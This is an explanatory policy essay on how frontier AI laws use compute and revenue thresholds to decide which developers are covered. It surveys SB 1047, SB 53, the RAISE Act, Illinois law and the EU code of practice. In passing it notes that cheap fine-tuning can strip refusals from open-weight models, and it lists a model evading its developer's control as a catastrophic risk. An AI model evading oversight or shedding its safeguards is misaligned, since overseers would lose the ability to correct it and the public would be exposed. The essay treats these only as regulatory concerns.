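# Who gets wrongly covered and who escapes when frontier AI rules use advance triggers

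## What an advance trigger is and the two ways it can go wrong

Frontier AI laws impose duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union included such duties in its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law since September 2025. The state laws target rare but very large harms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its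 developer or user.

An advance trigger is a test, applied before any harm occurs, that determines which models or developers a rule covers. A legislature cannot wait for a harmful incident to learn which developers it should have regulated, so it bases the test on a fact about a model or company that is easy to check, such as the amount of computing that went into the model.

The test relies on a fact that is easy to check but never exactly matches the one that matters, so it can go wrong in two ways. It can cover a developer or model that does not pose the danger the rule is meant to prevent (over-inclusion), or leave out one that does (under-inclusion). *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), a commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing resembling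 catastrophic risk, and says under-inclusion defeats the purpose of having the regime.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Most of these laws set their thresholds in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication on numbers with a decimal point. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, compares the count to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. A similar term, FLOPS, often means operations per second, a measure of chip speed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state and international frontier rules, mistakenly defines the legal unit as operations per second instead of total operations.

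The numbers are easier to grasp with a rough calculation. Training takes about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so that

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, which is nine times the threshold in the EU's AI Act and just under the 10^26 in the American state laws. (Where a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula counts only those.) One can also estimate the total from the hardware. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and busy 40 percent of the time, passes 10^26 operations in about 29 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million.

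California's count includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York and Illinois count the same things. A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one large run into a small first stage and a large second one.

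Legislators chose this measure for both practical and scientific reasons. Over many generations of models, developers have found that general performance improves fairly regularly with more training compute. A developer also knows the figure before training begins, because it has to reserve the chips, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it. Because runs of this size are expensive, a high threshold excludes nearly every university and start-up without anyone having to examine them. Sexton calls training compute a "workable proxy". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, describes thresholds in general as often "imperfect but necessary tools" and advises lawmakers to decide what they want a policy to achieve before choosing a threshold.

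Compute predicts general capability reasonably well, but general capability predicts danger less well, because danger also depends on what data the model learned from, what safeguards surround it and who can access it. The relation between compute and capability also doesn't single out a particular number as the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation finds "no strong technical basis" for the current definitions, and the history of the American figure supports that finding. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced 10^26 in October 2023, when no model on the market had reached it, as an interim value until the Commerce Department wrote a technical definition. The order is no longer in force, but three state legislatures have since written the interim value into statute.

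### The lines lawmakers have drawn

The table gives the main triggers and where each stood in December 2026.

| Measure | Trigger | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) | Signed 30 October 2023 | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the provider may contest; the Commission may also designate models below the line | Adopted June 2024 | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since 2 August 2025 |
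| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations costing more than $100 million; also fine-tuned versions of covered models, from 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million | Passed August 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in SB 53 | Signed 19 December 2025; amendment signed 27 March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
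| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Enacted; annual filing from 1 January 2027, safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, calculated a training run's cost from the average market price of cloud computing, so its second condition would have mattered more as computing grew cheaper. If the rent in the example above fell by half, the same run would cost about $70 million and fall outside the bill. CSIS gives the bill's threshold for fine-tuned versions as 10^25 FLOP, but the bill as passed required three times that, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. The EU also has a lower tier, which requires providers of models from about 10^23 FLOP to supply basic documentation and have a copyright policy. That figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, not from the Act.

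The version of New York's law that the governor signed in December 2025 covered models above 10^26 operations that had cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made from them by distillation (training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one) at a cost above $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), replaced all of that with California's definition. The change removed both a clause aimed at small but capable models and a cost floor that would have exempted some large ones.

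A trigger can be based on spending instead of operations. According to CSIS, a Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on computing across their models in the previous twelve months.

These thresholds can treat the same company differently. If a firm with $10 billion in revenue used 5 × 10^25 operations to train its largest model, the EU's Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, but the three state laws impose no duties on the firm. A start-up that has raised billions from investors, sells almost nothing and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations counts as a frontier developer in all three states, but its low revenue exempts it from their heavier duties. Those duties would apply if a large corporation controlled the start-up, because the revenue test includes affiliates. A small company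 that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model appears to fall outside the rules, at least in New York, where the definition depends on the computing power that the person itself "has used, or intends to use". The word "intends" also means that the law covers a developer when training starts, before the model is finished.

### Who is covered and what they must do

Arguments about these laws often confuse the trigger, which determines who is covered, with the duties, which determine what covered developers must do. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) explains that the law covers every developer above 10^26 operations and reserves some requirements for those that earn at least $500 million a year. CSIS, however, describes the law as covering only models whose developers meet this second trigger.

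Much depends on that second line in the Illinois and New York texts. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, giving its website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A company would put much of this on a product page anyway, and it may include the report in the technical document that usually accompanies a release. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days for an ordinary incident report, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

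A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year, summarize its risk assessments in each release report, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It must file a disclosure statement identifying its owners and pay toward the cost of administration. In Illinois, it must also hire an independent auditor each year from 2028.

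The burden of being wrongly covered depends on the developer's size. A company with $20 million in sales and a harmless model must publish a web page and set up a procedure for reporting incidents. New York's main penalty clause, which allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, applies only to large frontier developers, so the smaller company seems to face little under that clause if it neglects its duties. A large company with a harmless model must carry out the whole program. SB 1047 used a similar compute threshold to trigger far heavier obligations, including the ability to shut a model down completely, so the burden on a wrongly covered developer would have been correspondingly heavier.

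The same reasoning applies to the other error, which is less often noticed. Failing to cover a dangerous model adds only the harm that the duties would have prevented. If a law requires little more than a release date and a list of languages, failing to cover a dangerous model makes little difference.

Even when a company meets the trigger, its duties may not cover all of its models. The Illinois General Assembly requires a framework only for the company's frontier models. If one of the company's smaller models causes a critical incident, the act encourages the company to report it but does not require it to. New York's law also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. This exemption does not depend on how capable their models are, and it removes a group whose inclusion would have drawn complaints.

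### A hundred invented models

A model can be dangerous or harmless, and a trigger can cover it or miss it, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose, using made-up figures, that there are 100 models and five are dangerous in the sense the law intends. The trigger covers four of those five, but it also covers 19 of the 95 harmless models because they are large.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
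|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 4 | 19 (over-inclusion) | 23 |
| Not covered | 1 (under-inclusion) | 76 | 77 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

This line gets four out of five right in both columns, and still 19 of the 23 models it covers, or 83 percent, are harmless. Catching the fifth dangerous model as well would barely help, with 19 harmless models among 24. The cause is the rarity of danger. A fifth of a large group outnumbers nearly all of a small one. In general, if *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models the line catches and *f* the share of harmless models it catches, then

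share of covered models that are dangerous = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is 5 percent, the result is 17 percent. When *p* is 1 percent, it falls to about 4 percent, even if the line is just as accurate. Most covered developers can therefore be harmless even when the legislature drew the line well, and catching most of the dangerous models is not enough to show that it did.

Choosing a line requires weighing the errors as well as counting them, because missing a dangerous model and covering a harmless one do different amounts of harm. Suppose the duties cost $1 million per covered model, each dangerous model has a 2 percent chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, and the duties halve that chance. Covering a dangerous model then avoids $10 million in expected harm. The line in the table costs $23 million and avoids $40 million in expected harm, a net gain of $17 million. A higher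 line that catches three dangerous models and only five harmless ones costs $8 million and avoids $30 million, a net gain of $22 million, even though it misses two dangerous models instead of one.

Which line is better depends on the duties. If they cost $100,000 per model and work just as well, the lower line gains $37.7 million and the higher one $29.2 million, so the lower line is better. If they cost $1 million and cut the chance of disaster by only a tenth, both lines lose money. So a legislator cannot sensibly set the trigger before deciding on the duties.

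The table makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that somebody already knows which models are dangerous. Many of the duties exist to find that out, so an assessment that clears a harmless model still has some value. The second is that "dangerous" has one meaning. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that shows providers how to meet their duties under the AI Act, includes harmful manipulation among its systemic risks, as the Center for Data Innovation notes, but the state definitions do not. A model that is very good at manipulating people and at nothing else on either list would therefore be rightly covered under the EU code's definition but wrongly covered under California's.

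### Rules and standards

Legal theorists have long distinguished a rule, which settles in advance what facts count ("no more than 55 miles an hour"), from a standard, which leaves the judgment to whoever decides the case ("no faster than is reasonable"). The 10^26 threshold is a rule. The original RAISE Act also contained a standard, a ban on deploying any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

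Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner, in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), compared the economic costs of rules and standards. A precise rule helps people work out what the law requires of them and helps courts decide cases quickly. But it also covers some conduct the lawmaker didn't mean to cover and misses some that the lawmaker did. These errors increase as the conduct becomes more varied. A rule also goes out of date sooner than a standard, because it specifies which circumstances matter, and circumstances change. Both problems count against a compute threshold, because AI models vary widely and training methods change quickly.

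Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) explains why the errors cannot simply be corrected as they turn up. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs to spare its customers annoyance. The ban excludes well-behaved dogs that would bother no one, and it still admits badly behaved children. But if the manager admits every dog that seems unlikely to annoy anyone, he is judging each case for himself and no longer applying a rule about dogs. Schauer argues that a rule works as a rule only when people follow it even in cases where it gives the wrong answer. In return they get predictability and some protection against decision-makers who would judge badly if left free to judge. A frontier developer about to commit $100 million to a training run has an obvious interest in predictability. Whether the protection matters depends on how far one trusts a young regulator to recognize a dangerous model,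 and the parties to these debates disagree considerably about that.

*Rules versus Standards: An Economic Analysis* (Louis Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas what a standard requires is decided afterwards, case by case. Rules therefore take more work to write and less to apply, which makes them worth it when the same question comes up often. This supports a compute threshold if we count the thousands of companies far below it, each of which can establish in a minute, without a lawyer, that the law does not apply to it. The argument is weaker if we count only the developers near the threshold, who are few and rich enough to each bear an individual inquiry.

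Kaplow also pointed out that a rule errs mainly because it is simple, and that lawmakers can write complicated rules, a distinction the usual contrast blurs. SB 1047's cost condition, the revenue test in the three state laws and New York's abandoned distillation clause all complicate the rule in the hope of making it more accurate, though each condition brings its own mistakes. Revenue has no direct connection with danger, and the California Legislature concedes this in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

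The EU combines a line with a standard. The 10^25 FLOP line sets the default, and exceptions in both directions depend on whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. This should produce fewer errors than the line alone, but it gives up some of the certainty that makes a line attractive. A provider whose model was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP knows that the presumption applies but not whether its rebuttal will succeed, and a provider at 5 × 10^24 cannot be quite sure that the Commission won't apply the rules to it anyway.

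## The case that SB 1047 would have burdened the wrong developers

The 2024 fight over California's SB 1047 was largely about whether the bill covered too many developers. Investors, start-up founders, large AI companies and some prominent academics told legislators that it would burden people whose work posed no catastrophic risk. Senator Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote the bill, replied that it would impose requirements only on the largest laboratories. The two sides were often arguing about different drafts because Wiener kept amending the bill, so this section begins with the text the legislature passed at the end of August.

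### The bill as passed

A new model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs to count as a "covered model". For a fine-tuned version of a covered model, the thresholds were 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million for the fine-tuning alone. From 2027 a state agency could revise the two compute thresholds every year, but not the dollar thresholds, which rose only with inflation.

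The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) also created a second category, the "covered model derivative", which included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies altered without fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned for more than $10 million using no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Making a derivative did not by itself create any duties, but the original developer had to guard against harm from derivatives as well as from the model itself.

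Under the bill, before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and tampering, build the capability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests, its safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown. It had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and show the attorney general the rest on request. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight, as well as other harms of comparable gravity. The developer could not release a model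 that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, file a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

The attorney general could sue for a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. On a $150 million run, the maximums would be $15 million and then $45 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders.

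SB 1047 would have imposed some duties on companies that might never train a model. It would have required anyone operating a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, about the size of the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, to check the identity and purpose of customers who rented enough of it to train a covered model.

### What Wiener changed over the summer

The version the state senate passed in May had no minimum training cost. It also applied to any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so it would have covered more models each year as training became more efficient. Wiener removed the performance clause and added the $100 million minimum in June, according to Understanding AI's July newsletter article *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*.

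A second round of amendments followed on 15 August. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The main ones appear below with the complaints they addressed.

| Before | After 15 August | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Developers certified compliance under penalty of perjury | Developers sign a statement of compliance; no new criminal liability | Founders could go to jail over a bad prediction |
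| Developers had to give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Developers must take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law | Nobody can vouch for how a model will behave |
| The state could seek civil penalties before any harm | Penalties only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk to public safety | Premature enforcement |
| A compute test alone for fine-tuned models | A permanent $10 million floor as well | Small developers building on open models would have to comply |
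| A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, with a nine-member board above it | Too much bureaucracy |
| Developers specified their tests before training | Developers record their tests before release | Testing is iterative, so nobody can plan all of it in advance |

Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic, whose recommendations had shaped some of these changes, told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms, though the company still worried about broad enforcement and extensive reporting requirements. Most of the industry stayed opposed. CCIA (2024), a trade association, wrote with a wider coalition on 23 August that the amendments did not address the vast majority of its core concerns, above all liability.

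The dates of the opponents' letters matter because several came before the August changes, and some addressed even older wording. On 6 August, NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's national association, attacked a duty to exclude any "hazardous capability". That phrase is not in the bill as passed, and opponents writing a few days earlier were already quoting different wording.

### Start-ups in 2024

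In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, made the fullest argument that start-ups would have to comply from the outset. The firm called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because even early-stage companies routinely spent more than that on training. As evidence, it said that many AI start-ups, including several in its portfolio, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But the bill counted the cost of the computing used to train a single model, not the total a company had raised. A company that raised $150 million and spent $40 million on each of three models would not meet the threshold.

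Andreessen Horowitz also misread the bill when it said that three existing models were above the threshold, namely Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. The firm used 3 × 10^25 operations, which applied only to fine-tuning a model already over the main threshold. Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained these models from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26 operations. Meta put Llama 3.1 405B below that, at 3.8 × 10^25.

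In a letter to Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator on 1 July, Wiener (2024) answered that the bill did not cover start-ups and that no publicly released model had used 10^26 operations. According to a CalMatters transcript, he had already told a legislative committee that the bill was about models that, as far as anyone knew, did not yet exist.

Y Combinator had also warned that courts might apply the bill to ordinary software such as Google's search algorithm. The bill's definition of artificial intelligence was broad enough to include much ordinary software, but the bill covered a program only if it also passed both the compute test and the cost test.

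A more careful objection concerned how to calculate training costs. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, asked in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024) whether they included researchers' salaries, data, human feedback or earlier runs, and said that small teams could not afford to work this out. The bill's final text settles most of these questions by counting only computing power, at average cloud prices "as reasonably assessed by the developer", and treating the fine-tuning of someone else's model separately. It does not specify whether failed or experimental runs count, which could matter to a company close to the threshold.

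The bill's text contradicts the claim that it would have covered start-ups at once, at least for companies training models of the size then on the market. But Wiener overstated his side too. The bill did not exempt start-ups or set a revenue or headcount threshold. A company with 40 employees and a $120 million training run above 10^26 operations would have had to meet the same audit and protocol requirements as Google. Wiener used "startup" to mean a company that could not afford such a run, but Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in companies that can, did not use the word that way.

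### Start-ups in later years

Opponents had a stronger case when they argued about future models. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the compute used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer using as much training compute as Llama 3.1 405B required would pass 10^26 operations in about eight months. The firm compared the bill to the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted sales of "supercomputers" by their speed and would now apply to an ordinary smartphone. It also worried that the state might use its power to revise the threshold to cover smaller companies.

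The comparison with supercomputers would have been a good one for a bill that counted only operations. With the cost condition added, the line that a developer actually faced was

effective threshold = the larger of 10^26 operations and ($100 million ÷ price per operation).

Understanding AI estimated that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in mid-2024, so the bill's computing and cost thresholds were about equal. If computing had later become cheaper, a model would have needed more operations to reach the cost threshold and be covered. Export controls based on speed had the opposite effect, covering cheaper machines as chips improved. The agency could have lowered the computing threshold to any level, but a model that cost $90 million would still not have been covered.

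Midha made the opposite mistake about efficiency. He argued that as algorithms improved, models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations would match the models of 2024, and the threshold would "quickly expand" to cover them. That was true of the Senate's version, which had a performance clause. After Wiener removed the clause, a more efficient model was more likely to escape the bill than to be covered by it. Understanding AI drew that conclusion in July and raised the possibility that the cost floor would make the bill ineffective. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly on the related ground that it overlooked small models.

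A narrower prediction still holds: if frontier training budgets kept rising, some young companies with rich investors would eventually spend more than $100 million on one model and have to comply. Covering them would be over-inclusive only if their models were not dangerous, and the opponents' letters do not discuss whether they would be. For some opponents, that question did not matter. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer", with the law aimed at people who misuse models, and anyone who holds that view will object to any threshold.

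### Answering for other people's versions

The objection best supported by the bill's text concerned open-weight models. A developer that releases its weights can't control what others do with them. Meta, for example, trains its models to refuse to help with cyberattacks or bomb-making, but researchers have shown that a little fine-tuning can remove such refusals. SB 1047 would still have required the original developer to take reasonable care that derivatives of its model would not cause critical harm. Understanding AI concluded that the only safe way to comply might be to keep the weights private.

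Y Combinator argued, in a letter signed by more than 140 founders, that responsibility for misuse should rest with the people who misuse a model (quoted in Geek News Central's *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento*, 2024). Midha compared the rule to blaming a carmaker for accidents in cars modified by their drivers. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer for policy, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Understanding AI pointed out that somebody can make a bomb by filling a truck with fertilizer and diesel fuel, yet nobody asks the manufacturer to certify that this won't happen. It added that a model useful for attacking computer systems may be more useful for defending them, and that the bill did not make clear whether a developer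 could offset the risk with the benefit.

Supporters' best answer concerned the shutdown requirement, which critics called a "kill switch" and described as a ban on open models. Wiener replied that it applied only to models still in the developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz disputed this based on the early August text, but the final bill clearly required developers to be able to shut down only the models and derivatives they controlled. Calvin also pointed out that a developer would be liable for a harm only if its model had caused or materially enabled it, so the developer would not be liable if a criminal could have done as well without the model.

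Wiener's argument from existing law was weaker. He wrote that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, and that SB 1047 added only a narrow power for the attorney general to sue after a catastrophe. Andreessen Horowitz answered that contracts between software companies and their customers often bar negligence claims for purely financial loss. The final text went beyond ordinary negligence law by voiding contract terms that waived or shifted liability under the act, and by allowing penalties for violations that had created an imminent risk but not yet harmed anyone. A violation that led to bodily injury or property damage could also bring penalties, even if the harm was not catastrophic.

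Some supporters did not mind that the bill might stop certain releases. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that if SB 1047 stopped a release, that was "a sign that they should have been stopped." This position is consistent for someone who thinks that a model able to help cause mass casualties should not be free to download. It offers little to a developer who thinks its model is harmless but cannot prove that every version strangers might make would be harmless too.

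In August 2024, a start-up that wanted to adapt a large open-weight model would probably have picked Llama 3.1 405B, and the bill would have imposed no duties on anyone because that model was below the threshold. Suppose instead that Meta later releases a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for $200 million. At the 2024 price, each million dollars the start-up spends on fine-tuning buys about 10^24 operations.

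| Fine-tuning budget | Operations it buys | Is the start-up a "developer"? | Is its version a "derivative"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 2 × 10^24 | No | Not under the fine-tuning clause |
| $15 million | 1.5 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| $15 million, after prices fall 60 percent | 3.75 × 10^25 | Yes | No; it is a new covered model |

At $2 million, the start-up meets neither half of the fine-tuning test and has no obligations to the state. Andreessen Horowitz's warning that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law is therefore wrong about the bill as passed. Meta's responsibility is less clear. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, said the $10 million rule left the original model's developer responsible for cheaper fine-tuning, and most readers probably took it that way. Read literally, however, the clause on fine-tuned copies covers only those that cost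 more than $10 million to fine-tune. The $2 million version would count as a derivative only if a court applied the clause on copies "combined with other software", perhaps once the start-up had built it into an app.

This looks like a drafting error, since cheap fine-tuning can easily remove safeguards. It would not have helped Meta much, because Meta's safety protocol would still have had to address the risks of "post-training modification", which included fine-tuning at any price. Meta also could not have released the base model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would materially enable a critical harm.

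At $15 million, the start-up passes the cost test but buys only half the operations that the compute test requires, so it still has no duties. Its version now fits the definition of a derivative, however, so Meta must take reasonable care over a model that another company has spent $15 million changing. If computing then becomes 60 percent cheaper, the same budget passes both tests, and the start-up must write its own protocol, hire its own auditor and be able to shut its model down. The opponents were right about the bill on this point. The August amendments protected the people who modify open models but left the companies that release them exposed.

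### Fear of liability among developers outside the law

Few start-ups would have had duties under SB 1047, but many depended on companies that would. In a comment attached to the *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill, Nvidia researcher Siddhartha Jain wrote that the bill would make it too risky for large organizations to release their weights. Another of the letter's 228 signatories, the head of a health-care start-up, said his company could not do its work without open models. Academics gave the argument much of its credibility. Ion Stoica of Berkeley and Yann LeCun of New York University signed the letter. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford also opposed the bill, and Representative Nancy Pelosi cited her approvingly when explaining her own opposition. *Lies and deception*, a newsletter rebuttal of the campaign against the bill, called Li's claims about it false.

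Under the bill, Meta would have had a reason to stop releasing its largest models, though the text alone cannot settle whether it would have done so. The strength of that reason depended on how well Meta's lawyers could predict what "reasonable care" meant. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said at Y Combinator in July that he would have a hard time knowing how to comply, and Sherman objected that the bill told developers to meet standards that did not exist. On 11 August, Wiener (2024) replied to a similar complaint from Representative Zoe Lofgren, citing draft federal guidance and the safety commitments that large developers had made in Seoul, and said that a legislature that waited for complete standards would never act.

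The August amendments listed factors for courts to consider, including how a developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, worried that under this kind of standard any developer would be safest copying everyone else, and a company that tried a new approach to safety would take on extra risk. The comparison with peers gives his worry some basis, though no single factor was conclusive under the bill.

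Y Combinator's most alarming claim was that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener called this a scare tactic because perjury requires a knowing falsehood, not just a mistaken forecast. Andreessen Horowitz argued more subtly that officers would have to swear to uncertain judgments about risk, and that their lawyers would advise them to list every conceivable danger, making the documents long and useless. Removing the perjury clause resolved the first objection and weakened the second. By then thousands of founders may have heard that they faced prison, and if that frightened some of them, the campaign against the bill caused part of the chilling effect.

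Opponents also predicted that companies would leave California. In a letter of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) said the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The company mainly demanded that the federal government, not California, regulate national security risks, and it did not claim that start-ups would have to comply. Wiener responded that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI did single out the safety protocols and the new board but objected to a state running them, not to what they required.

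Moving out of California might not have freed a developer from the bill's duties. Wiener said they applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters, but the bill's definition of a developer mentions no location. Andreessen Horowitz argued that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders, so a company could avoid the duties by moving. Judges would have had to decide who was right. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, wrote beneath the *Open Letter* that the company had begun moving its corporate offices out of the state. This is the campaign's most concrete statement about leaving, but he made it while asking for a veto, and it concerns offices, not research or releases.

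Andreessen Horowitz also noted that Apple and Meta had held back AI products in Europe because of regulation, but the article it cited on Apple concerned the EU's competition law for large platforms, not its AI rules. It quoted figures from CompTIA, a technology trade association, showing that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023 and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs. Those losses predated SB 1047, and the figures do not separate the effect of regulation from other causes. Wiener countered that people had wrongly predicted the same exodus over California's privacy law, but he gave no figures.

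The largest numbers in the campaign against the bill measured the AI industry rather than the harm the bill would do to it. NVCA wrote that more than 4,200 Californian AI start-ups had raised $159 billion since 2020, and that over 850 had raised $31 billion in 2024 alone. It took both figures from PitchBook, which tracks private investment, and did not estimate how much of the money the bill would put at risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Newsom that generative AI would contribute between $2.6 trillion and $4.4 trillion a year, which was the consultancy McKinsey's estimate of the technology's value. Neither Andreessen Horowitz nor OpenAI estimated compliance costs or job losses.

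Opponents had one economic forecast to cite, an analysis by Encina Advisors that CalChamber publicized in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024). It concluded that substantial parts of California's AI-related industries would close or leave the state if the bill passed, because established companies and start-ups alike would face uncertainty over liability. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, was campaigning against the bill at the time. The governor vetoed the bill five weeks later, so the prediction could not be tested.

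## The case that the EU code of practice asks too much

Comparable duties did take effect in Europe. The AI Act describes them in a few general phrases, and the code of practice sets out specific steps for meeting them. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code after hearing from nearly 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The code is optional and the Act was already law by then, so companies that objected to the code would have the same duties without it.

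### Two tiers of duties

The Act's lower tier covers all providers of general-purpose models, meaning companies that develop a model and put it on the EU market. They must document how they built the model, give the businesses that build on it the information they need, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Two of the code's three chapters deal with this tier. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) sets out three measures for the documentation duties and includes a standard form. The copyright chapter commits signatories to finding and respecting the notices that rights holders use to keep their works out of training data. Models released under free and open-source licences are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

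The upper tier covers models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP unless the provider shows otherwise. Under Article 55, providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against theft and attack. The code's third chapter, on safety and security, covers these duties and is the subject of most complaints about excessive safety rules.

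The requirements increase sharply between the tiers. A company that doubles its training run from 6 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP goes from needing only documentation and a copyright policy to needing a full safety program.

### The Safety and Security chapter step by step

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. A provider first writes a framework explaining how it will judge and reduce risk. For each of the main risks, it defines measurable tiers of capability, describes the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release, and then review it at least once a year.

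Next, the provider identifies the model's risks. It must always include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for others, using a list of examples that ranges from major accidents to animal welfare. The chapter narrows this search by counting a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could have a significant, widespread impact on the EU market.

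Evaluation takes the most specialized labor. The teams that test the model need technical skill and knowledge of the particular risk, and the code gives a PhD or three years of relevant work as examples of qualifications. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the provider looked early for a qualified evaluator and found none. After release, the provider must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

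The provider then decides whether the risks are acceptable, allowing a margin for error. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. The safeguards might include filtering the training data, monitoring what users ask or restricting who can use the model. They must withstand attempts to remove them.

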